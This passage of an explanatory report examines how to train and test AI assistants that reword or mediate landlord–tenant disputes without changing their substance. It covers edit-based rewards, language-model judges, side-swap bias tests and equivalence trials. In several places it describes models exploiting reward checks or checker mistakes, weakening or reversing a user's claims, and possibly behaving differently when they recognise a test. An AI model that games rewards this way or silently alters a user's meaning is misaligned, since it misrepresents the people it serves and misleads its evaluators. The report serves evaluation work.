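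Ziegenbein and colleagues trained four versions, each with a different balance between appropriateness and keeping the original meaning. People then ranked the results alongside rewrites by hired human writers. The version rewarded only for appropriateness came first 45% of the time, and the human rewrites came first 20% of the time. But in a separate rating of how well the rewrites kept the original meaning, that version scored only 2.65 out of 5. The most faithful version scored 4.75 but came last in 52% of the rankings. The human rewrites averaged 3.48 for meaning, so people also find it hard to make an argument appropriate without changing it.

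These judges were reading other people's rants, so they lost nothing when a rewrite dropped the point, whereas a tenant may lose $1,500 if a rewrite drops theirs. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that an author might judge the rewrites differently and suggest that future work consider the author's view.

The researchers also deliberately let the model add and delete content. In *Polite with AI*, an article from their institute, L3S, Ziegenbein explains that making an argument appropriate requires changing its content as well as its style. That is reasonable for a forum that would otherwise delete the post, but wrong for a tenant who only wants a calmer letter. In rare cases, judges noticed that the favorite version had reversed or neutralized the author's stance, for instance by changing "not" to "is" or by adding counterarguments. Short arguments were especially prone to this, and the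 tenant's original message is a single sentence.

### Rewarding separate edits

The 2026 system from Ziegenbein and colleagues suggests separate changes within sentences instead of a full rewrite. During training, each edit had to pass three checks:

- The new sentence must be similar enough in meaning to the old one. An embedding model compares the two, and their similarity must exceed 0.6757, a threshold that about 99% of human edits in a large collection would clear.
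- The sentence must stay at least as fluent as before when the author accepts this edit alone.
- The sequence of kept, deleted, added and replaced words must look like something a human editor would do. Scattered changes across a long sentence tend to fail.

The reward for a set of edits was

R = α · r_arg + (1 − α) · r_edit

Here r_edit is the share of edits that pass all three checks. To calculate r_arg, the system applies only the passing edits, and a classifier then scores from 0 to 1 how appropriate the whole argument has become. If no edit passes, r_arg is 0. The researchers set α to 0.5.

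Suppose the model suggests four edits to a tenant's letter. Three pass, and the letter with those three edits scores 0.8 for appropriateness. Then r_edit is 0.75, and

R = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.775

If the model had left out the failing edit, r_edit would have been 1 and the reward 0.9. The model generates eight sets of edits for each argument, and training moves it towards the higher-scoring ones, so it learns to suggest fewer edits that fail. Unlike the 2024 system, it can't make up for a change of meaning with extra politeness, because an edit that fails the similarity check doesn't count towards the appropriateness score.

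Ziegenbein and colleagues tested several systems on the same 225 arguments:

| System | Edits passing all three checks | Edits passing the similarity check | Arguments that became appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 system with equal weights | 23% | 57% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before edit training | 54% | 82% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after edit training | 67% | 92% | 42% |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 62% | 94% | 62% |

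The last column shows results, as judged by a classifier, with every edit applied, including those that failed a check. The trained system preserved meaning far better than the 2024 system but fixed fewer arguments in one round. Repeating the process for 11 rounds raised its figure to 66% but caused the drift from the original content described earlier.

Most of the improvement over the 2024 system came before any edit training. The older system used a weaker model and wrote full rewrites, from which the researchers had to extract the edits. Llama 3.1 did much better when they just prompted it for separate edits. Training then added 13 percentage points to the share of edits that passed all the checks.

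Human raters saw an even smaller benefit from training. On a 5-point scale for preserving meaning, they gave the 2024 system 3.13, the prompted Llama 4.29 and the trained Llama 4.41. The trained Llama's only statistically significant gain over the prompted one was in fluency. Without any special training, GPT-5 passed the similarity check about as often as the trained model. A developer with access to a strong model might therefore gain more from asking it for separate edits than from weeks of work on a reward.

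The better evidence for training comes from versions in which the researchers removed part of the reward. When they removed the similarity check from the reward, 70% of edits passed that check, compared with 92% under the full reward. Training can evidently teach a model to preserve what the reward measures. But when they removed the fluency check, only 35% of edits were fluent enough, compared with 66% for Llama before training. Qualities that the reward leaves out can get worse, because the model can score better on the rest by making them worse.

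Hostility was the hardest problem to fix. Edits aimed at "toxic emotions", the kind a dispute assistant would mostly make, passed all the checks 68% of the time, compared with 76% for edits aimed at unclear meaning.

The published failures include changes of meaning that the averages don't reveal. The 2024 system replaced the sentence "This is no different" with a claim that the government makes women undergo screening before they run for office. Before its edit training, Llama misread "a whole norther wold", presumably a misspelling of "a whole nother world", and wrote about immersing yourself in "a northern world".

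The trained system made a subtler mistake when it edited an author's claim that some children "don't understand anything" except physical education. It changed the quoted words to "may not understand the value of", which broke the grammar. Ziegenbein and colleagues list this as a fluency error, but the edit also turned a flat assertion into a tentative one about something else.

### A weaker claim that passes every check

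An edit can weaken a claim without breaking the grammar. If the tenant writes "You kept my deposit without any right to it" and the model changes "kept" to "may have kept", the tenant is now raising a possibility instead of making an accusation.

This edit would probably pass all three checks. The two sentences share almost all their words, so their embeddings should be very similar. The new sentence is fluent, and human editors often insert a hedge. The appropriateness score might even rise, because the classifier's definition of an inappropriate argument includes not being open to other people's views. The reward could therefore train a model to weaken claims. The fluency results make this a real concern, since the reward doesn't measure certainty either.

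A better reward would compare the claims in the old and new sentences. Some language models can judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task called *natural language inference*. If an edit preserves a claim, the old and new sentences should each follow from the other. Changing "you kept it" to "you may have kept it" would fail this test, because the second follows from the first but not the other way round.

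Suppose this edit was one of the three that passed in the example above. With the added check, only two of the four edits pass. If the letter scores 0.7 for appropriateness without the hedge, the reward falls from 0.775 to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6. Training would then favor another way of sounding polite, such as adding "please" to the demand.

The check would also have to cover demands and deadlines, which aren't claims. It could be too strict, and might block changing "you stole my deposit" to "you kept my deposit without any right to it" because the two aren't quite equivalent, even though many tenants would want that edit. The assistant could still offer such an edit with a note explaining what it changes. The model would probably learn to exploit the checking model's mistakes, so developers would need to test the results with people.

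Checking edits one at a time can't prevent directional bias either, because the bias shows up only across many letters. A developer could address this by training the model on matched letters from tenants and landlords and penalizing it whenever it weakens one group's claims more than the other's.

### Separate edits or a full rewrite?

Separate edits let a writer accept some changes and reject others, which a full rewrite doesn't. If a tenant writes "You stole my deposit and you know it", an assistant might suggest replacing "stole" with "have no right to keep" and deleting "and you know it". The tenant can accept only the first edit and send "You have no right to keep my deposit and you know it", which is less hostile but still alleges bad faith. With a full rewrite, the tenant would have to notice that the allegation was gone and work out how to put it back.

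The main drawback is the effort of reviewing the edits. The trained system produced more than five passing edits per argument, and the arguments were short. A tenant faced with a page of suggestions may click "accept all", which has the same effect as accepting a full rewrite. An assistant could reduce the work by applying spelling corrections automatically and asking only about edits that affect an accusation, a reason or a demand.

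Small edits also can't fix every letter. If the tenant's main request is buried under three paragraphs of abuse, moving it to the top may help more than changing any single word. Ziegenbein and colleagues admit that their method may not handle such reorganization well. A full rewrite can reorganize the letter and make its tone more consistent. The assistant could write one if the tenant asks, then compare it with the original and list any claims that were lost.

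LinkedIn seems to have moved towards narrower writing help. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that in 2026 it discontinued its tool for improving posts, after more than two years, and cite a news report that it had launched a proofreader.

### Will people choose the more faithful assistant?

Developers may have little commercial reason to build a more faithful assistant. Röttger and colleagues suspect the distortions arise because developers train models to write text that human raters like, and raters may like text that sounds confident and well informed. Their reranking system made writers less keen on the AI's paragraphs, and the judges in Ziegenbein and colleagues' study preferred the less faithful rewrites.

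These results come from two different groups with little to lose. The judges rated strangers' arguments, and the writers expressed their own views but never had to deal with a reply. A tenant might love a confident letter on the day they send it and regret it when the landlord disproves a claim the assistant added. Developers who collect ratings before the landlord replies would count that letter as a success.

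The loss in popularity also isn't enormous. With reranking, writers still strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own almost half the time. A housing charity or a court that provides an assistant doesn't need to win over every user and could reasonably accept this loss, though a company competing for subscribers might not.

Part of the conflict comes from developers asking "Which version do you prefer?", which rewards a letter for being impressive. They could instead ask a reader to state what the tenant is claiming and asking for, then ask the tenant whether the reader got it right. A letter that impressed the reader but misrepresented the tenant would then get a low reward.

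## How could one verify that an assistant influences only the process?

A developer who promises that an assistant "only changes the tone" is making a claim about what would have happened without it. To test the claim, someone has to decide how much change in substance is too much. An assistant has process-only influence on a given kind of dispute if, compared with the same disputes without the assistant:

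- the tone improves by at least an amount fixed in advance;
- the stance of nearly every message stays within a set margin of the original, and the average shift stays within a smaller one;
- the parties' later views differ, on average, by less than a set margin;
- the terms they settle on differ, on average, by less than a set margin.

The condition about tone is necessary because an assistant that did nothing would meet the other three. The tester needs two margins for messages, one to limit large changes to any single message and one to limit small biases across many. The margins should reflect what the parties stand to lose. In a dispute over a $1,500 deposit, a tester might allow an average difference of $50. The developer shouldn't choose this figure alone, since a wide margin makes the test easier to pass.

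If the assistant rewords messages, a tester can compare each message with its original. But a recipient, such as a landlord, can't read both versions of a letter for the first time. Testing whether the assistant affects the parties' views or the terms they agree to therefore requires comparing disputes randomly assigned to use the assistant with disputes assigned not to. If the assistant is a mediator, there is no original text to compare.

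An assistant can also fail the condition about terms through its effect on tone, without any leakage. A tester could check for this by adding a third group, in which a careful human editor removes only the insults. If the settlements in that group match those in the assistant's group, tone is probably the explanation.

### Comparing the two texts

The easiest test to pass is whether messages are still about the same topics. Argyle and colleagues turned the gun-law messages of more than four words into embeddings, sorted them into clusters, and had GPT-4 label the clusters with topics such as background checks and school safety. The originals, the rewordings and the messages that the assistant left alone fell into these clusters in almost identical proportions (χ² = 0.150, N = 871, p = 1.00). This is good evidence about topics, because the small χ² means that the proportions hardly differed,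 not just that the sample was too small to reveal a difference. But a rewording could reverse a message's position and still pass this test, since "guns save lives" and "guns cost lives" have the same topic.

Embedding similarity compares each rewording with its original, but it can miss an added or deleted "no". A stricter check tests whether each version entails the other. The assistant has probably removed something if the rewording no longer entails the original, and probably added something if the original doesn't entail the rewording.

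A signed stance score shows which side a change favors. To use one for deposit disputes, a tester would have to build a classifier from tenants' and landlords' letters. The classifier may still work on text in a different format. An abortion-stance classifier that Tsirtsis and colleagues built from single-sentence web arguments classified 84.4% of Twitter posts correctly, compared with 87.6% for one built from Twitter posts.

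These scores can change even when the position expressed stays the same. One post, "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!", counted as opposing atheism. Gemma 3 27B's version kept the idea and added thanks for "the ultimate gift of freedom". The score fell from 0.165 to 0.052, although both versions express the same faith and neither mentions atheism.

Human readers who don't know which version they are reading are the best check, but they are expensive. Röttger and colleagues collected 2.9 million ratings of about 10,000 paragraphs on 29 questions, or about ten readers per paragraph for each question. A tester could use the same design with more specific questions, such as what the writer says the landlord did, whether the writer says the landlord knew, and what the writer wants and by when. Different people should read the original and the rewording, so that seeing one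 doesn't affect anyone's answers about the other.

The table lists the predicted results of applying these tests to rewordings of "You stole my deposit and you know it". The predictions are based on how each test works, not on measurements.

| Rewording | Topic | Similarity | Two-way entailment | Stance score | Blind readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped claim: "You still have my deposit." | Misses | Probably misses | Catches | Probably catches | Catch |
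| Changed certainty: "You may have stolen my deposit." | Misses | Probably misses | Catches | May catch | Catch |
| Added reason: "You stole my deposit, though I left the flat spotless, and you know it." | Misses | May catch | Catches | May catch | Catch |
| Replaced term: "You withheld my deposit and you know it." | Misses | Probably misses | Catches | Probably misses | May catch |
| Reversed stance: "I understand why you had to keep my deposit." | Misses | Probably misses | Catches | Catches | Catch |
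| Firm rewording: "You have kept my deposit without any right to it, and you are aware of that. Please return it." | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Probably no alarm | May raise alarm |

Two-way entailment catches every kind of leakage but also flags the firm rewording, so it works better as a first filter than as a final test. People can then decide whether the changes it flags matter.

### Can a model do the checking?

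Checking thousands of pairs by hand is slow, so testers often use a language model as a judge. But a model may be less neutral as a judge than it is in conversation. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected roughly 900 questions that tend to divide people, including moral dilemmas and policy controversies. Five models were fairly neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but took sides much more often when they scored opposing answers, even though they could call a tie.

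The judges in that study also gave weight to how well each answer reasoned and presented its case. This is a problem for testing rewordings, because the assistant's version nearly always looks more polished. A judge asked which letter makes the stronger accusation might choose the polished one even though the assistant has removed the accusation. It would be safer to ask the judge what each letter accuses the landlord of.

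Phrasing can affect models' judgments too. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) had four small open models rate their agreement with policy statements from 1 to 7. They then changed the grammar of each statement but not its meaning, for instance by starting it with "It is the vaccination certificate that". Such changes typically shifted the ratings by half a point to a little over one point, which was more than the ratings varied across repeated runs of the same sentence. The larger models gave steadier ratings. The models were rating their own agreement, not judging a writer's stance, so the finding applies only indirectly to judges. Still, a judge that reacted to grammar this way would report changes of stance where there were none.

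A tester can measure a judge's errors before relying on it. Half of the practice pairs should mean the same thing, such as "You kept my deposit" and "What you kept was my deposit". In the other half, someone plants a change, such as deleting "and you know it". Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless pairs and catches 80% of the planted changes. If the assistant really alters 30 letters in 1,000, the judge will flag 24 of those and about 49 of the other 970. Two-thirds of its alarms will be false, and the apparent rate of leakage will be 7.25% instead of 3%. Because the tester knows the error rates, they can correct the figure:

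true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03. The correction works only if the judge makes errors on real letters about as often as on the practice pairs, and this must be true for tenants and landlords separately. If the judge misses more changes to tenants' letters than to landlords', a biased assistant could look fair.

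### Swapping the sides

A *side-swap test* runs the same dispute with the parties' positions exchanged, to see whether the assistant treats them alike. To test rewording, one could give the assistant a tenant's letter saying "You stole my deposit and you know it" and a landlord's letter saying "You wrecked my flat and you know it". Suppose readers rate many such letters before and after rewording, on a scale from 0 (the landlord is entirely right) to 100 (the tenant is entirely right). If tenants' letters move by an average of −12 and landlords' letters by +5, the assistant has weakened both sides' claims, by an average of 8.5 points. It has also favored landlords, since the signed average is (−12 + 5) / 2 = −3.5. A tester should report both numbers, because the signed average would be zero if the assistant weakened both sides' claims equally.

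Tenants and landlords are never in equivalent positions, because the landlord has the money and the law gives each side different duties. The assistant may also have good reason to respond to evidence. The tester could therefore vary the facts separately from the roles, giving dated photographs to the tenant in half of the disputes and to the landlord in the other half. Each party would also write first, and be the angry one, equally often. If the assistant treats a tenant with photographs worse than a landlord with photographs, evidence can't explain the difference.

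With a mediator, the tester has to count how often it asks each side for proof, explores that side's proposals or expresses sympathy. In the British divorce case, the mediator hardly explored Paul's wish to sell the family home. The transcript alone can't show whether the mediator was favoring Hazel or the outcome she wanted. To find out, a tester could rerun the session with Hazel wanting to sell and Paul wanting to stay with the children. A mediator that still neglected the sale would be favoring an outcome, whereas one that now explored it in detail would be favoring Hazel.

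Producing the swaps by exchanging "tenant" and "landlord" in a form letter may give misleading results. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared political prompts from real chat logs with prompts built from templates and prompts that a model had written using real ones as examples. People ranked the model-written prompts about as realistic as the real ones and the templated prompts as less realistic. Models picked out the templated prompts even more sharply than people did. The two kinds of artificial prompt also led to different estimates of the same model's political leaning. A model that recognizes a test might behave differently from usual, although Chalkidis didn't establish that this happens. For disputes, the best starting point is probably real letters from both sides, carefully rewritten to create the swapped versions.

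### Guessing the assistant's leaning

One could also show people only the assistant's interventions and ask which side it favors. The designers of Sway, the classroom chat platform, ran a version of this test on their AI facilitator by asking outside readers to look for bias in its transcripts. Anthropic has trained its Claude models towards a similar goal in politics, answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025).

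Suppose observers read one set of interventions from each of 200 disputes between landlords and tenants, balanced so that neither side has a better case overall, and guess which side the mediator favors. If the interventions don't reveal a leaning, observers should choose the landlord in about half of the disputes, and chance alone would usually keep the figure between 43% and 57%. If they choose the landlord 70% of the time, the mediator seems to favor landlords. Observers' own sympathies could produce the same result, so the tester should also show them interventions by a mediator secretly instructed to favor one side. If observers can't tell which side that mediator favors, their failure to detect a leaning in another mediator isn't good evidence of neutrality.

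The tester could also have a model guess. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, hid a Reddit user's last message and had a model infer from the rest of the conversation whether the user was positive, neutral or negative about an AI model such as DeepSeek. The model's guess matched the label based on the full conversation 78% of the time. The proposal here is to try a similar model on a mediator's questions, where it might detect patterns that people overlook.

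Neither kind of observer can reliably notice a missing question from the interventions alone. Someone reading only the mediator's side of Paul and Hazel's session wouldn't know that Paul had made a proposal that deserved more attention. The tester should repeat the exercise with the full transcript.

### What developers' bias tests measure

The large AI companies already test their models for political bias, and Anthropic's method resembles a side-swap. It gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A Claude model graded each pair on whether the answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing perspectives, and whether the tested model refused.

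| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic cautions that it couldn't configure all the models the same way. GPT-5 and Gemini, for example, ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The company was still using this test in June 2026. Its report on Claude Sonnet 5 puts the model's even-handedness score within about a percentage point of two earlier Claude models' scores.

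A good score is weak evidence that an assistant can reword a message without changing its substance. The tasks that Anthropic lists don't include mediating or editing a user's own message, and each test consists of one short request and one answer. One of the criteria rewards acknowledging the other side. That can be a virtue in an answer to a political question, but the criterion would also reward leakage, such as adding "although you may have had your reasons" to a tenant's letter when the tenant never made that concession.

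In Anthropic's checks on its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. But judges that agree can all be wrong in the same way. *IssueBench* (2026), which uses 2.49 million realistic writing requests to measure bias on political issues, reports very similar biases in ten models. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, a fault shared by the soft rewording of the tenant's message.

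OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. Each of 100 topics has five versions, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to;
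- refusing without a good reason.

Under OpenAI's principle, a model "may mirror the user's tone" as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. This separates process from substance, but it applies to the model's own answers. An assistant that rewords a user's messages has to do nearly the reverse, changing the user's tone while keeping their one-sided case.

On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, OpenAI's older models scored at worst 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was greatest on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. That is worrying for dispute assistants, which deal mostly with charged messages. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but this is partly because few people ask politically slanted questions, and the estimate doesn't measure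 how often bias appears when they do.

Other researchers ask users for their impressions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. But a model can seem neutral in conversation and still slant the texts it edits.

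Tsirtsis and colleagues had models complete a statement of belief on each topic, scored the opinion expressed, and compared it with the bias in the models' rewrites. The correlation was 0.41, so differences in stated opinion accounted for only about 17% of the variation in rewriting bias. This figure is rough because the comparison has only 30 points, from five models and six topics. On atheism, the models' stated opinions and their rewriting bias pointed in opposite directions. A developer who wants to know how an assistant rewrites deposit letters therefore has to test it on such letters rather than rely on its stated opinions.

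### Why "no significant change" isn't enough

Suppose researchers give the assistant to 100 people and withhold it from another 100, then ask everyone how far they side with the tenant, from 0 to 100. The assisted group scores 1 point higher on average, and the difference isn't statistically significant. If the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are, is 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5, so the researchers can't rule out a shift of 5 points. A developer could therefore claim to have shown neutrality just by running small studies.

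An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The tester fixes a margin in advance, say 2 points, and starts from the assumption that the assistant's effect is at least that large. The data then have to rule out both an increase of 2 points or more and a decrease of 2 points or more. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. The ordinary test and the equivalence test can give any combination of results:

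| Estimated shift | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.5 to 4.5 | No significant change | Fails |
| 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 | No significant change | Passes |
| 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Significant change | Passes |
| 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.1 | Significant change | Fails |

In the third case the assistant does change views, but by less than the margin.

To have an 80% chance of passing when the assistant truly has no effect, the number of people each group needs is approximately

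n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 comes from the 80% chance of passing, which leaves a 10% risk of failing on each side. With σ = 15 and δ = 2, n is about 964. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many people, or about 3,850 per group, because the formula squares the margin.

The tester needs even more people if the analysis includes both partners in each conversation, because their answers aren't independent after they've talked. If partners' answers have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 1.2 times as many people, or about 1,160 instead of 964. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand reduces the number by much more. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the requirement by 64%, from 964 to about 350.

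Argyle and colleagues' gun-law experiment found no evidence that the assistant moved opinions on gun policy, but in a trial of its size, that doesn't show the effect was negligible. Each group had a little over 500 people. If opinions had a standard deviation of 15 on a 100-point scale and the researchers made no adjustment for earlier answers, even a perfectly neutral assistant would have only about a 40% chance of passing an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

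Even a 2-point margin may be too wide for an assistant that edits most of the posts on a forum. With that margin, the 1.41-point persuasive advantage of AI-assisted paragraphs in the British experiments would count as equivalent to zero in a large enough trial.

When the test compares settlements, each dispute counts as one observation. If payments have a standard deviation of $500 and the margin is $50, each group needs about 1,700 disputes. The tester also has to include disputes that end without a deal and record what the landlord eventually paid, because counting only the settled ones would be misleading if the assistant affects which disputes settle.

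### Shifts that cancel out

An assistant can pass an equivalence test on averages while changing nearly every result. Suppose that without a mediator, half the tenants are in the right and recover the full $1,500, while the other half are in the wrong and recover nothing. The average recovery is $750. If an AI mediator persuades everyone to split the money, the average is still $750, so the assistant passes the test even though each tenant in the right has lost $750 and each tenant in the wrong has gained $750.

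To catch this, the tester should have an expert rate the strength of each case before the trial starts, then compare settlements separately for strong and weak cases. The tester should also test tenants' and landlords' views separately, for the same reason.

Comparing the spread of results can reveal shifts that the tester didn't anticipate. If an assistant pushes half the people up by 10 points and half down by 10, at random, the average stays the same but a standard deviation of 15 rises to about 18. If it pulls people towards the middle, the standard deviation falls. This check can miss shifts when some people move apart while others move together, because the two effects can cancel out. A trial with real people can't measure each person's shift, since nobody goes through the same dispute both with and without the assistant.

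### What simulated disputants can replace

A tester can put a simulated disputant through the same dispute twice by having a model play the landlord, showing it the original letter, resetting it, and then showing it the reworded one. This is practical to repeat thousands of times with the sides swapped, and it doesn't put anyone's deposit at risk.

Zhang and colleagues did something similar with 1,821 Reddit conversations. They replaced the last message a user had received from someone else and had a model predict the user's stance again. By their measure, paraphrasing that message shifted the predicted stance by only −4% on average, while adding new arguments in favor of the AI model under discussion shifted it by 44.8%. This is encouraging for a dispute test, because a simulated reader that responds to new arguments but little to wording could help find rewordings that add a reason.

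But Zhang and colleagues stress that their results concern simulations and aren't evidence that real people would change their minds. Real landlords may be far less responsive to arguments, especially when agreeing costs them $1,500, and far more responsive to insults. Simulated disputants are therefore good for finding problems to investigate and comparing versions of an assistant, but they can't show that its effect on people is within a margin. If an assistant passes with simulated landlords, the developer still needs a trial with people.

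### A test protocol

The stages below are ordered from least to most expensive, so a developer can fix an assistant that fails an early stage before recruiting anyone. The last column lists the closest precedent among the studies discussed so far and marks what is only a proposal.

| Stage | What the tester does | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the limits | Publishes the margins and the required improvement in tone before testing | Proposal |
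| 2. Check the judges | Measures how often they miss planted changes and flag harmless ones | Anthropic compared graders with one another; planted changes are a proposal |
| 3. Compare texts | Runs two-way entailment and signed stance scores, then has blind readers check a sample | Tsirtsis and colleagues for stance scores, Röttger and colleagues for readers; two-way entailment is a proposal |
| 4. Swap sides | Exchanges roles, evidence, anger and speaking order | Anthropic for political requests; rewording and mediation are a proposal |
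| 5. Guess the leaning | Has observers read the interventions, then the full transcripts | Sway's designers, with transcripts |
| 6. Run a trial | Assigns the assistant at random and tests views and terms for equivalence, by side and by strength of case | Argyle and colleagues for random assignment; the equivalence test is a proposal |

Every stage also needs a *positive control*, a version of the assistant with a known preference that the test ought to detect. Tsirtsis and colleagues used one to check their stance scores. They varied Gemma's instructions in seven steps, from "You strongly support conservative views", through no added line, to "You strongly support liberal views". The bias moved in the expected directions. For example, more liberal instructions made rewrites more favorable to Hillary Clinton and less favorable to Donald Trump.

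For deposit disputes, the instructions could range from "You strongly sympathize with landlords" to "You strongly sympathize with tenants". Including several levels in between shows how sensitive the test is. If it detects only the strongest preference, an assistant that passes might still have a moderate preference. The tester should also include a tool that only corrects spelling, which ought to pass. If it fails, the test is probably detecting noise or harmless changes.

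Nobody should use a deliberately biased assistant on people with real deposits at stake, so the positive control would need volunteers who play roles for small sums and receive an explanation afterwards. Because role-players may argue less fiercely than real tenants, the trial of the actual assistant should still include real disputes, with the parties' consent.

Most developers of small dispute tools couldn't find the 3,400 deposit disputes needed for the final stage, but they can run the earlier stages and claim only what those results support. A developer who has completed only stages 1 to 4 could tell users how often the assistant changes a claim and whether it does so more often for tenants than for landlords, but couldn't promise that it doesn't affect the settlement. A new version of the underlying model may behave differently, so the developer would have to repeat these stages with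 every update.
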